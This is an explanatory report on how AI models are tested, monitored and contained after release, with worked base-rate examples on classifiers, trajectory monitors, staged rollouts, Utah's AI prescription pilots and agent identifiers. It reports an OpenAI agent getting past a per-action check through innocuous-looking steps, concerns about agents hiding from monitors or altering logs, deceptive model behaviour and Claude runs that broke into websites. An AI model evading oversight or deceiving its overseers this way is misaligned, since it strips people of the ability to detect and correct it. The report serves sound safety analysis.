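Tests had also slowed an earlier release that summer. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model and was expanding its safety tests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after confirming those abilities and strengthening protections against harmful use.

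OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear change from 2025, when it overruled uneasy testers. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), this time it acted on concerns that its researchers had raised. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block releases. After that failure, it promised to treat deceptive behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even if the evidence was partly a matter of judgement and users liked the model.

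Tests can catch a fault like this because it is common. If a model deceives people in 1% of tasks, testers have a 99% chance of seeing it do so at least once in 460 trials. So GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that tests can stop a model with a common fault, but little evidence that they can catch a fault that occurs once in a million tasks.

### Is gradual release prudent, or an experiment on the public?

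If tests can't find every failure, a company can release a model to a few people first and watch for problems. OpenAI argues for this approach, which it calls iterative deployment. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations. With 1% of the traffic in the earlier example, it would occur about 10 times a day instead of 1,000, and an attentive company could find it before releasing the model to everyone else.

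Critics can reply that those ten people are test subjects. Bengio and colleagues compare gradual release to drug trials, which begin with small, controlled groups and expand as evidence accumulates. But patients in a drug trial agree to take part and know that the drug may harm them, and the manufacturer needs outside approval to run the trial. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected people to notice little difference. The release was also hardly gradual, since OpenAI took only two days to extend the update from a small trial to everyone, and the small trial's result was wrong in any case.

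Jackson (2026) takes the objection about outside approval further in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. He thinks OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and deserves credit for it, but he argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The same company could make the opposite choice next time, perhaps when a competitor is a week from launching.

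The objection about consent is easier to meet, because developers can test on volunteers who understand the risks. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said that it would sometimes offer an early version of a model to people who volunteer to test it. But volunteers are probably more confident with technology than the average user, and someone in the early stages of psychosis may be less likely to sign up or to report a problem, so testing only on volunteers can make a trial less representative.

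Still, some failures appear only in use, so a company that refused to expose anyone to an imperfect model could never release one. Gradual release is better than giving an untried model to 500 million people in a weekend, but it works best for failures that show up quickly. Emotional dependence may take months to develop, so a company that watches 1% of its users for a week would see very little of it. Users may notice it first. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where posts about attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported the problem.

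## How well can providers monitor for harm?

Providers can catch much of the harm they already know how to recognise if it appears in a single message. They are worse at catching harm that builds up over weeks, happens outside the conversation or passes through several companies' agents. Harmful conversations are also rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

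The fastest monitors are classifiers, small models that label text as harmful or harmless. Anthropic runs one on Claude's inputs and another on its outputs. It trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, gathers the published figures. On 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

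If one conversation in 10,000 were a jailbreak attempt, a million conversations would include 100 attempts. The classifiers would stop about 82 that would otherwise have succeeded, and would cause about 3,800 extra refusals, nearly all of harmless requests. Those extra refusals are probably acceptable for a system meant to keep people from making weapons.

Classifiers wrongly refuse some honest users much more often than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on the method, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26% of those in a much harder specialist test. A working chemist would therefore get refusals far more often than the average user. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes without letting more attacks through, so the problem should shrink as classifiers improve.

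Classifiers built for text can also misclassify an agent's actions. *Parallax* (2026) tested a filter on 50 legitimate actions. At its strictest setting, the filter blocked 18 of them, 14 because a classifier trained to detect prompt injections flagged ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, as attacks. At the default setting, which passes such actions to a second model, the filter blocked none. With only 50 trials, the true rate of wrongly blocked actions at this setting could be as high as about 6%, which would mean several a day for a busy agent.

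A classifier runs in a fraction of a second, so it can stop a reply before the user reads it. But it checks only a short stretch of text, so it can miss signs of a suicidal crisis that are spread over several ordinary requests.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 105 false alarms for each correct flag.

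On a service with 100 million conversations a day, this monitor would raise about a million flags a day. If each reviewer worked eight hours a day and spent one minute per flag, the provider would need about 2,100 reviewers on duty every day, and over 99% of what they read would be innocent.

The usual remedy is a second, more careful monitor that checks only what the first one flagged. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the formula. A monitor's likelihood ratio is the share of harmful cases it flags divided by the share of harmless cases it flags, which here is 0.95/0.01 = 95. The odds that a flag is correct are the odds before any check, multiplied by this ratio. A second monitor multiplies them again. If it catches 90% of the harmful cases it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, its ratio is 45, and the odds are

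1/9,999 × 95 × 45 ≈ 0.43,

or about 2.3 false alarms for each true one.

The multiplication works only if the two monitors make independent mistakes. *Agentic Security* warns that two differently worded prompts to one model tend to fail on the same inputs, and calls such a pair "one detector with extra latency". The table uses invented error rates to show how much this matters over a million conversations.

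| Set-up | Harmful conversations caught, out of 100 | Harmless conversations flagged | False alarms per true one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First monitor alone | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Independent second monitor added | 86 | 200 | 2.3 |
| Second monitor repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 86 | 1,180 | 14 |
| Looser first monitor (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%), independent second | 89 | 1,000 | 11 |

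A second stage also misses some cases that the first one caught, and can't recover any that the first one missed. A provider can loosen the first monitor, as in the last row, but the second one then has to process about five times as much. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes the same trade-off in a filter with several stages, where passing on more cases reduces misses but takes more time and computing. For toxic language, a setting that passed on more cases raised the delay from 59 to 75 milliseconds, which no user would notice, so the main drawback is the extra computing.

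Anthropic and OpenAI both now monitor for harm in stages. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic's newer system first applies a simple formula to Claude's internal activity, then sends suspicious cases to a larger system that reads each reply together with its prompt. The two stages use different evidence, so their mistakes are probably more independent than those of two models reading the same text. OpenAI tries to prevent biological misuse of GPT-5's reasoning models with a fast classifier that recognises the topic, followed by a reasoning model that decides whether the user may have the answer.

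### Monitors that read whole trajectories

Some harm is visible only in a series of actions. OpenAI learned this when its long-running model got past a check on single actions with steps that each looked acceptable. It then built a monitor that reads the trajectory as it grows and can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user can tell the agent to continue. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

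Letting the user decide whether the agent should continue works when only the agent is at fault. It would not stop a fraudster, who would click "continue", and someone running three agents may click it without reading. A monitor for misuse has to report to the provider instead of the user.

Trajectory monitors cost more to run than classifiers because they read more text. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI has nevertheless extended its monitoring for misalignment (behaviour that goes against what the developer and user want) to all work with tools in the public version of GPT-6 Astra.

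These monitors can flag an agent quickly, but people may be slow to respond. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI incident in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. Before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, about a month passed between the first warning signs and the alarm on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

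Rein, who works at the testing organisation METR, argues that agents are still fairly bad at hiding what they do and leave plenty of evidence in their reasoning and logs. A more capable agent might alter that evidence, so Rein wants companies to protect the software that records and displays an agent's actions as carefully as any other security system.

### Grouping conversations to find unknown patterns

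Classifiers and trajectory monitors mostly look for harm that someone has already described. Anthropic built Clio, which it presented in December 2024, to find patterns that nobody has thought to look for.

1. A model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, and the system hides groups that contain too few people.
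4. An analyst browses the groups without reading the conversations.

If 400 accounts each ask for a friendly text message about a delayed parcel, a classifier will probably pass every request. Clio could group summaries of the 400 requests, and an analyst might recognise a scam. The provider can then write a classifier to detect it. This process takes much longer than blocking a message, so Clio helps later victims more than the first ones.

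Clio can't find a harm that only one person is planning, because it hides small groups. Its developers also acknowledge that it can't establish what a user intends and that its findings about Claude may not apply to other companies' models, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic later adapted the idea to agents that operate a computer, by summarising each session and then summarising the summaries. OpenAI's audit of 700,000 real replies after the release of GPT-5.4 had a similar purpose. It could reliably detect only faults that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. At 100 million replies a day, it could miss a slightly rarer fault that occurs more than 2,500 times a day.

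### Reviewers and users

A human reviewer can often tell a novelist's murder plot from a real one, which is hard for a classifier. But reviewers usually read only what a machine has flagged, and the number of flags grows with the number of users. OpenAI's small team of reviewers couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it received. Participants in Rao's workshops said that organisations often have no clear plan for responding when they find something odd.

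Users know about some harms that logs don't show. If Ana's agent gives her bad tax advice, the conversation may look helpful to every monitor, and she learns of the mistake only when she is fined. Her complaint is then the only signal, and it comes months late. Workshop participants warned that most people ignore requests for feedback and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. Others don't know they can report a problem.

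Some victims are especially unlikely to complain. A man whose agent agrees with his delusion has no reason to report it. An old woman who has lost money to a voice agent on the phone isn't a customer of the company that runs the model, and she probably doesn't know which company that is.

### Outside researchers

Outsiders can check whether a company's monitors cover as much as the company believes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to besthub.dev's summary, *Can AI Go Rogue?*, Anthropic's monitor caught over 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios, and OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its agent traffic escaped automatic monitoring.

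METR's later estimate for OpenAI was much worse. In October 2026, METR looked at internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or on models of equal or greater power, and found that OpenAI's system could monitor only 75% to 94% of their traffic, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). This estimate and the earlier one come from different months and may define traffic differently. Coverage matters as much as accuracy, because a monitor that catches 95% of the harm in 75% of the traffic catches only about 71% of the total if the harm is spread evenly. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws METR found in its live safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

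These studies cover employees' agents, so they are only indirect evidence about customers' agents. Monitoring employees' agents should be easier, because a company has full access to its own logs and machines and has no customer privacy to respect.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, up from "very low" in the previous report. Part of the argument relies on monitoring the agents that Anthropic's own staff use. Programs that read the records afterwards do most of this monitoring, but some classifiers can block an action immediately.

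The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts one step of the argument in *Anthropic Risk Report*. As he summarises it, a misaligned model would have to think about causing serious harm so often to succeed once that the monitors would catch it at least once. This is plausible if each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. A monitor that catches 80% of attempts would then miss three in a row only 0.8% of the time. But if the model has found something that the monitor can't recognise, all three attempts may escape for the same reason.

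Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

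The agreement that risk is low is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Models keep getting more capable, so a safety case that depends on their limited abilities will eventually stop holding unless monitoring improves.

Two failures support METR's doubts and illustrate that even an accurate monitor is little help if it is switched off or nobody reads its output. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz points to 141,006 test runs in which Claude had unintended internet access. Three of them led to break-ins at real websites, and Anthropic found out only from a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

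Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Anthropic had already begun to address the complaint about access. On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, with no company veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Given the timing, the announcement wasn't a reply to METR's doubts about monitoring.

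Giving METR more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, though on a different subject. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors develop AI faster. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

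As Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic can probably fix what it gets wrong if AI safety mainly requires competent operations. A classifier gap is an operational problem of this kind, but an agent that learns to hide from its monitor would be much harder to fix.

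### What NIST found

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, is the broadest survey of the problem. Staff at NIST, the US government's standards institute, held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers, then sorted monitoring into six categories. The table lists each category with some of its gaps and obstacles.

| Category | What it checks | Some gaps and obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- |
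| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few agreed baselines, and often no correct answers to compare with |
| Operational | Whether the service runs steadily | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Little knowledge of who the users are or how their behaviour changes |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Models that behave deceptively are hard to detect |
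| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Little tracking of violations of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people's lives | No agreed measures of benefit, and incident records that miss widespread harm |

Some problems affected every category. There were no trusted standards for monitoring, companies had little incentive to report incidents, and qualified staff were hard to find. Competition also rewarded quick releases more than careful oversight. One participant complained that existing incident records depend heavily on what the news covers.

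Comments at the workshops were more often about human factors, and less often about security, than the literature was. Practitioners may therefore worry more than researchers about ordinary users. That would fit the evidence on emotional dependence, where the people at risk aren't attackers.

The report collects opinions and doesn't measure how well any monitor works. Its literature review also ended in June 2025, before OpenAI's trajectory monitors and METR's studies. Some gaps are probably smaller now, but the lack of shared information clearly remains.

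### Where nobody is looking

Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their data. The provider can still run a classifier on each message as it passes, because that requires no storage. But if a slow attack is spread over many sessions, the provider has no record of those sessions to compare. The customer may keep its own logs, which helps if the customer is honest.

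Transcripts of voice calls leave out tone, so a provider can check tone after a call only if it keeps the recording. Recordings identify people more readily than text does, so this check intrudes more on privacy than the same check on a written chat.

A lot of harm also happens outside the conversation. A provider can see that a teenager talks to an agent for four hours a night, but not that she has stopped seeing her friends. It can log an email an agent sent without learning that the recipient lost her job because of it. Rao and colleagues ask how incident reports could capture harm that is spread across thousands of people and perhaps invisible in any one of them. Monitoring conversations individually can't solve that problem, however accurate the monitoring is.

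Chains of agents are probably the hardest case to monitor. Suppose Ana's agent asks a travel company's agent to book a trip, and that agent asks a hotel's agent for a room. The hotel's agent invents a local tax, the travel company's agent adds it to the bill, and Ana's agent pays. If each agent runs on a different provider's model, no single provider has a record that looks like fraud. The first has a record of a normal payment, the second of a price passed along, and the third of a hotel quoting a tax.

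Sharing logs would help, but the logs may contain personal data that the companies can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing them. Agents also have no standard identifier that would let investigators match the three records. Even if the companies cooperated fully, messages take time to travel, so no one could record what every agent in a large network is doing at the same instant.

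### Monitoring against privacy

An agent's logs can contain a person's medical questions, marriage troubles and bank balance, so thorough monitoring is a serious intrusion. The logs also contain other people's private information. Whenever Ana's agent checks her email, Ben's messages to her enter the model's input, though he never agreed to let her provider read them.

People who know that someone may read their messages might also hide the problems they most need help with. If a frightened user stops mentioning suicide because their last conversation triggered a review, the monitor detects fewer crises even though the user is worse off.

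The Clio paper describes a trade-off between privacy and granularity. A summary of a thousand conversations doesn't expose anyone, but providers can't use it to help a particular person. A record detailed enough for that would usually identify the person. Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem, because the time and details of an agent's actions can reveal whose agent it was.

A sensible compromise is for the provider to check everything automatically, keep most of it only briefly, and let people read only what two independent stages have flagged. By the arithmetic above, reviewers would see about 285 conversations in a million, about 200 of them harmless. The provider could keep serious cases for longer and let an outside auditor check that reviewers read only flagged conversations. Users would still have to trust the provider, and the provider would lose some of its ability to investigate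 slowly developing harm later.

### When to alert the police or family

Where the law lets providers decide whether to warn someone about a threat, they have to weigh the risk of missing a real threat against the risk of raising a false alarm. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might refer cases to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm, because of the private nature of conversations with ChatGPT.

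Base rates make this decision harder than it looks in any single case. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a real plan to hurt someone, and a service has 100 million conversations a day. The two independent monitors from the earlier example would catch about 86 of the 100 real plans and wrongly flag about 20,000 other conversations. If human reviewers then recognised every real plan that was flagged and cleared 99% of the false alarms, the police would receive about 200 false reports a day, more than two for each real one. Some of the resulting police visits would frighten innocent people, and a few might end violently.

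The case for calling the police is strong when a user names a victim, a time and a means, and a reviewer believes the threat. Someone could die if the provider waits for certainty. Vague anger, fiction and morbid questions are much weaker grounds, because they are common and nearly always harmless.

Suicide calls for a different balance because the person in danger is also the one whose privacy is at stake. A call to an emergency service can save someone who has already taken an overdose. For someone who has talked about suicide for months without a plan, a police visit may be more harmful than a good conversation and a helpline number. The provider also may not know where the person is.

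Calling a user's family can do harm. A parent or husband may be the reason for the distress, and a message from the provider could reveal the user's sexuality or plan to leave. Contacting someone the user has chosen avoids much of this danger, so providers should ask users to name a trusted contact early, when they are calm enough to choose.

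## What limits the damage when an agent fails?

Some failures will get past both testing and monitoring, so an operator also needs ways to limit the damage they do. Suppose an online shop has an agent that decides refund claims and pays the ones it approves. It gets 1,000 honest claims a day, averaging $50 each, and 40 of them are for more than $200. A fraudster claims that a $600 laptop arrived broken, and the agent approves the claim and pays.

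The shop can survive losing $600, but whatever deceived the agent once will probably deceive it again, at any hour. Suppose the fraudster and his friends make 200 such claims over 24 hours, 140 of them for orders they never placed. The table uses these invented figures to show what the shop would lose with each measure on its own.

| Measure | Lost to fraud that day | Cost to honest customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
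| None | $120,000 | None |
| Refunds only for the claimant's own orders, to the card that paid | $36,000 | About 20 a day, with gifts or closed cards, need a person's help |
| Limit of $60,000 a day on all refunds | About $42,000 | About 650 wait until the next day |
| A person approves refunds over $200 and catches 90% of false claims | $12,000 | 40 wait for a decision |
| Every payment waits three days, and the shop notices in time | $0 | All 1,000 wait three days |

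### Permissions and limits

Letting the agent pay only for real orders is an example of "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its job requires. The shop's payment software enforces the rule outside the model, so the rule holds even if a message deceives the agent. Defences against prompt injection make an agent less likely to fail, and narrow permissions limit the damage it can do if it still does.

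*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends least privilege, budgets, and credentials that work only for particular tools. It also warns that safeguards can make an agent less useful. The loss of usefulness is small for an agent that handles refunds, because the shop knows in advance what the agent has to do, but much larger for a general assistant like Ana's. A NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take. One option is to start with very little access and let the agent request more for a single task, but then Ana has to answer the requests.

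Spending limits reduce losses even if nobody understands the attack. The fraudsters still take $42,000 under the shop's daily refund limit, because they share the budget with honest customers and ask for more each time. A limit on each account would inconvenience fewer people, but a gang could get around it by opening many accounts. The shop probably needs both limits, and the daily one may still block refunds to honest customers in the week after Christmas.

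### Human approval

Human approval makes the most sense for large or irreversible actions. If the shop combined approval with the rule about real orders, a reviewer would see only 60 of the false claims. At the same 90% catch rate, the loss would fall to $3,600, although false claims about real purchases are probably harder to spot.

The 90% catch rate is optimistic, because people get used to approving. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. If the shop's reviewer caught only 46% of the false claims, the shop would lose about $65,000.

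On an ordinary day, nearly all refund requests are legitimate, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. The shop can test whether a reviewer is careful by planting a few false claims and counting how many the reviewer catches.

The reviewer's workload matters as well. At five minutes per claim, 40 claims take a little over three hours, but the 240 claims on the day of the fraud would take 20 hours. A law that Utah's AI office drafted in November 2026 addresses this problem for clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists five kinds of check that the draft does not count as "meaningful review". They include review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time, and any arrangement in which the output goes ahead unless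 the clinician stops it.

Fraudsters can also avoid review by staying under the threshold. If they made all 200 claims for $190 each, they would get $38,000 and the reviewer would see none of the claims. Sending a random sample of small claims to the reviewer would help, but it would mean more work and longer waits.

### Actions that can be undone

Actions need less approval when the operator can reverse them. The shop could hold payments for three days or give store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it. An agent can move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, and save an email as a draft that goes out an hour later.

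These delays only help if someone notices the problem before the delay ends. They also make the agent slower, and a customer who needs the $50 for food may be worse off with an agent that takes three days than with a person who takes one. Some acts can't be made reversible, such as showing a medical record to a stranger, so approval is worth more for those.

### A trial with the actions blocked

Before the agent pays anyone, the shop can run it on real claims with its actions blocked. Staff handle each claim as usual. The agent reads the same claim and requests a payment, but the software only records the request. After two weeks, the shop can compare 14,000 of the agent's decisions with those of its staff, and no customer has lost anything. Deployment simulation does something similar with past conversations, but this trial uses the shop's current claims and tools.

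The shop pays for the work twice during the trial. It also can't see what would have happened next, because no customer receives the agent's replies. Fraudsters have no reason to look for weaknesses in an agent that doesn't yet pay out money, so a good result is mainly evidence of how the agent handles honest customers.

The shop should decide in advance what result would stop the launch. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes a readiness score in which one critical failure, such as misuse of a tool, blocks release whatever the average score. Bousetouane works for the company behind the score, but the rule is sensible, because an agent that decides 99.9% of claims correctly and once tries to refund a whole day's sales is not ready.

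### Staged release in Utah

After a trial like this, an operator can let the agent act for a few people under close review and relax the review as results come in. Utah is doing this in a one-year pilot that began on 5 October 2026. An AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can prescribe only approved creams and other topical treatments, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases.

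| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

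These are the company's figures, as reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes two physicians and a monthly sample, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician and a weekly sample.

To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. A serious event at any stage returns every prescription to human review.

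By the rule of three, seeing no serious events in 100 patients rules out only rates above about 3%, and seeing none in 500 rules out rates above about 0.6%. That is probably acceptable for acne cream, which seldom does serious harm, but would not be for blood thinners. A problem that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and 39% among the first 500.

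The agreement test is better at detecting common faults. With 100 prescriptions, an AI with a true agreement rate of 90% would pass only about 6% of the time. But an AI with a true rate of exactly 95% would fail about 38% of the time, so the test is poor at judging borderline cases.

The 10% sample can detect a sudden change. If Nolla issued 2,000 prescriptions a month and the share of bad ones rose from 1% to 10%, the reviewer would see about 20 bad prescriptions a month instead of 2. But if one prescription in 1,000 was wrong and the patient never complained, the sample would include such a case only about once every five months.

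The agreement rate also depends on how the company counts agreement. In an older Utah pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Human Progress reports that at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. If the two judged independently, each could have agreed with only about 83%. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and sent the rest to a physician, and reviewers thought 31% of those referrals were overly cautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's decisions, though the state has begun an independent review.

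These numbers would reveal little about deliberate deception, because nearly all early patients are honest. In a status update on Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also potential weaknesses that outside testers found by attacking the system. Similarly, a shop that watched only its first 100 refunds could miss a gang of fraudsters who first appear at the 5,000th.

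Critics doubt that the stages are enough. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, because the board thinks renewals need a fresh clinical assessment. Utah's draft law also doesn't count checking afterwards or checking a sample as meaningful review, so under it Nolla's later stages would have no meaningful review. The draft would allow such systems only under a temporary agreement with the state.

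The pilot's stages seem to be more than a formality. Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total to leave its first phase, but the state changed this to 250 in each group of medicines, which makes it harder for good results with blood pressure pills to hide bad ones with antidepressants. In November a practitioner still had to authorise every request. The drawback is that patients have so far had little of the speed the pilot promised, and the state had no robust evidence of benefit at the time of its update.

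### Stopping and undoing

When the shop notices the fraud, it has to act quickly, because it is losing $5,000 an hour.

1. It pauses the agent, so that no new claims go through. A monitor can trigger this automatically.
2. It revokes the agent's credentials at the payment company, in case a copy is still running.
3. It cancels any payments that haven't gone out yet.
4. It hands the claims to staff or to an older model, and looks for the cause.

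Pausing only works if someone has the authority to pause the agent and does so. OpenAI once took two and a half hours to stop an agent after a person had begun reviewing it. The same delay would cost the shop $12,500. Credentials that expire every hour would limit the loss even if everyone was asleep, but the agent would stop working whenever the system that renews them broke down.

Returning to an older model is the usual remedy for a bad update, but it doesn't change the agent's memory. If the agent noted during the fraud that laptops from this supplier need no photo, the older model would keep paying fraudulent refunds. The older model may also be easier to deceive. The shop could restore the memory from a backup, but it would lose the week's accurate notes too, including those about refunds the agent had promised to honest customers. If the shop recorded where each note came from, it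 could delete only the bad ones.

Stopping the work is also harder if the agent has started other agents. It may have assigned one helper to check photos and another to make payments, each with its own credentials. Revoking the first agent's credentials wouldn't stop the helpers unless their credentials depended on the first agent's. If the first agent had also asked a courier company's agent to collect 60 laptops, the shop could only ask the courier to cancel.

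The hardest agents to stop may be those that people depend on. A shop that has dismissed its refund staff can't easily rehire them, and without the agent, 1,000 people a day would wait for their money. Utah's fallback has the same weakness. If Nolla had reached 2,000 prescriptions a month and had to return to approval by two physicians, the physicians would need to do 4,000 reviews a month. At five minutes each, that is more than 330 hours of work. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* does require applicants to have a plan for moving back a phase if results get worse.

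People can become attached to a model too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. A provider that finds a fault in a popular companion agent may therefore hesitate to withdraw it, and withdrawing it suddenly could hurt the lonely users the provider most wants to protect.

### Identifiers and shared records

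If customers' own agents had sent the 200 false claims, the agents would look like 200 strangers to the shop. If each agent had a verified identifier, the shop might see that 150 of them belonged to one operator, block that operator and warn other shops.

A useful identifier would probably list the agent's operator, model provider and permissions, along with an expiry date and a contact for complaints. It might also name the principal, or only confirm that a known company can identify them. Booth and colleagues leave open which details are essential and whether they should be fixed or change with each task. They also ask how to issue, update and revoke the cryptographic keys that prove an identifier is genuine.

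A company can issue identifiers for its own agents. When agents deal with other companies, the issuer could be the model's provider, a public authority or one of several competing private firms, like those that issue the certificates that prove a website's identity. Providers already know their customers, but someone who runs an open-weight model has no provider to issue an identifier.

Identifiers would be more useful if each company logged them next to the agents' actions in shared activity records. In the earlier case of the invented hotel tax, investigators could then match the three companies' records. They could also find the helpers that a faulty agent had started. But the fraudster's agent could be properly registered and still lie about the laptop, and criminals who mass-produce verified accounts would presumably get identifiers too.

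The main objection is privacy. A record of everything Ana's agent does would show where she shops, which doctor she writes to and when she looks for a new job. Using a different identifier for each task would make it harder to combine these records, but also harder for shops to recognise a repeat offender. A reasonable compromise is to let only the issuer link an identifier to a person, and only after a serious complaint, though Ana would then have to trust the issuer.

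Another objection is gatekeeping. If shops and banks refused agents without an identifier, the issuers of identifiers could keep out competitors, hobbyists and people without official documents. Several issuers and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. So would requiring identifiers only for actions that can do real harm, such as payments, and letting anonymous agents read public web pages.

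### How far the standards have got

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It asked the public about threats to agents, and AgentWiki lists sessions, planned to start in April, about what keeps particular industries from adopting agents. In the initiative's paper on identity, Booth and colleagues propose building on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a service give a program a token with limited rights instead of a password. MCP already uses OAuth. Another candidate, SCIM, could help companies create and revoke agents' identities across many systems at once.

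The paper outlines a possible project and consists mostly of questions. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a 10 November talk on that feedback and NIST's next steps. The planned result is a practical guide with worked examples that companies could choose to follow.

NIST also intends to start with agents inside businesses, where they are easier to monitor and control. It may cover external agents from untrusted sources later. The guide could therefore help the shop limit its own refund agent and shut it down quickly, but not find out who is behind the agents that send it false claims.

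## Who is answerable for the harm?

When every limit on an agent fails, the victim bears the loss unless the law makes someone else pay. Suppose a property company runs an agent that its staff use to deal with landlords. An outsider poses as the manager and falsely tells the agent that Carl, a local builder, steals from his customers. The agent emails this to 300 landlords, and Carl loses $40,000 of work.

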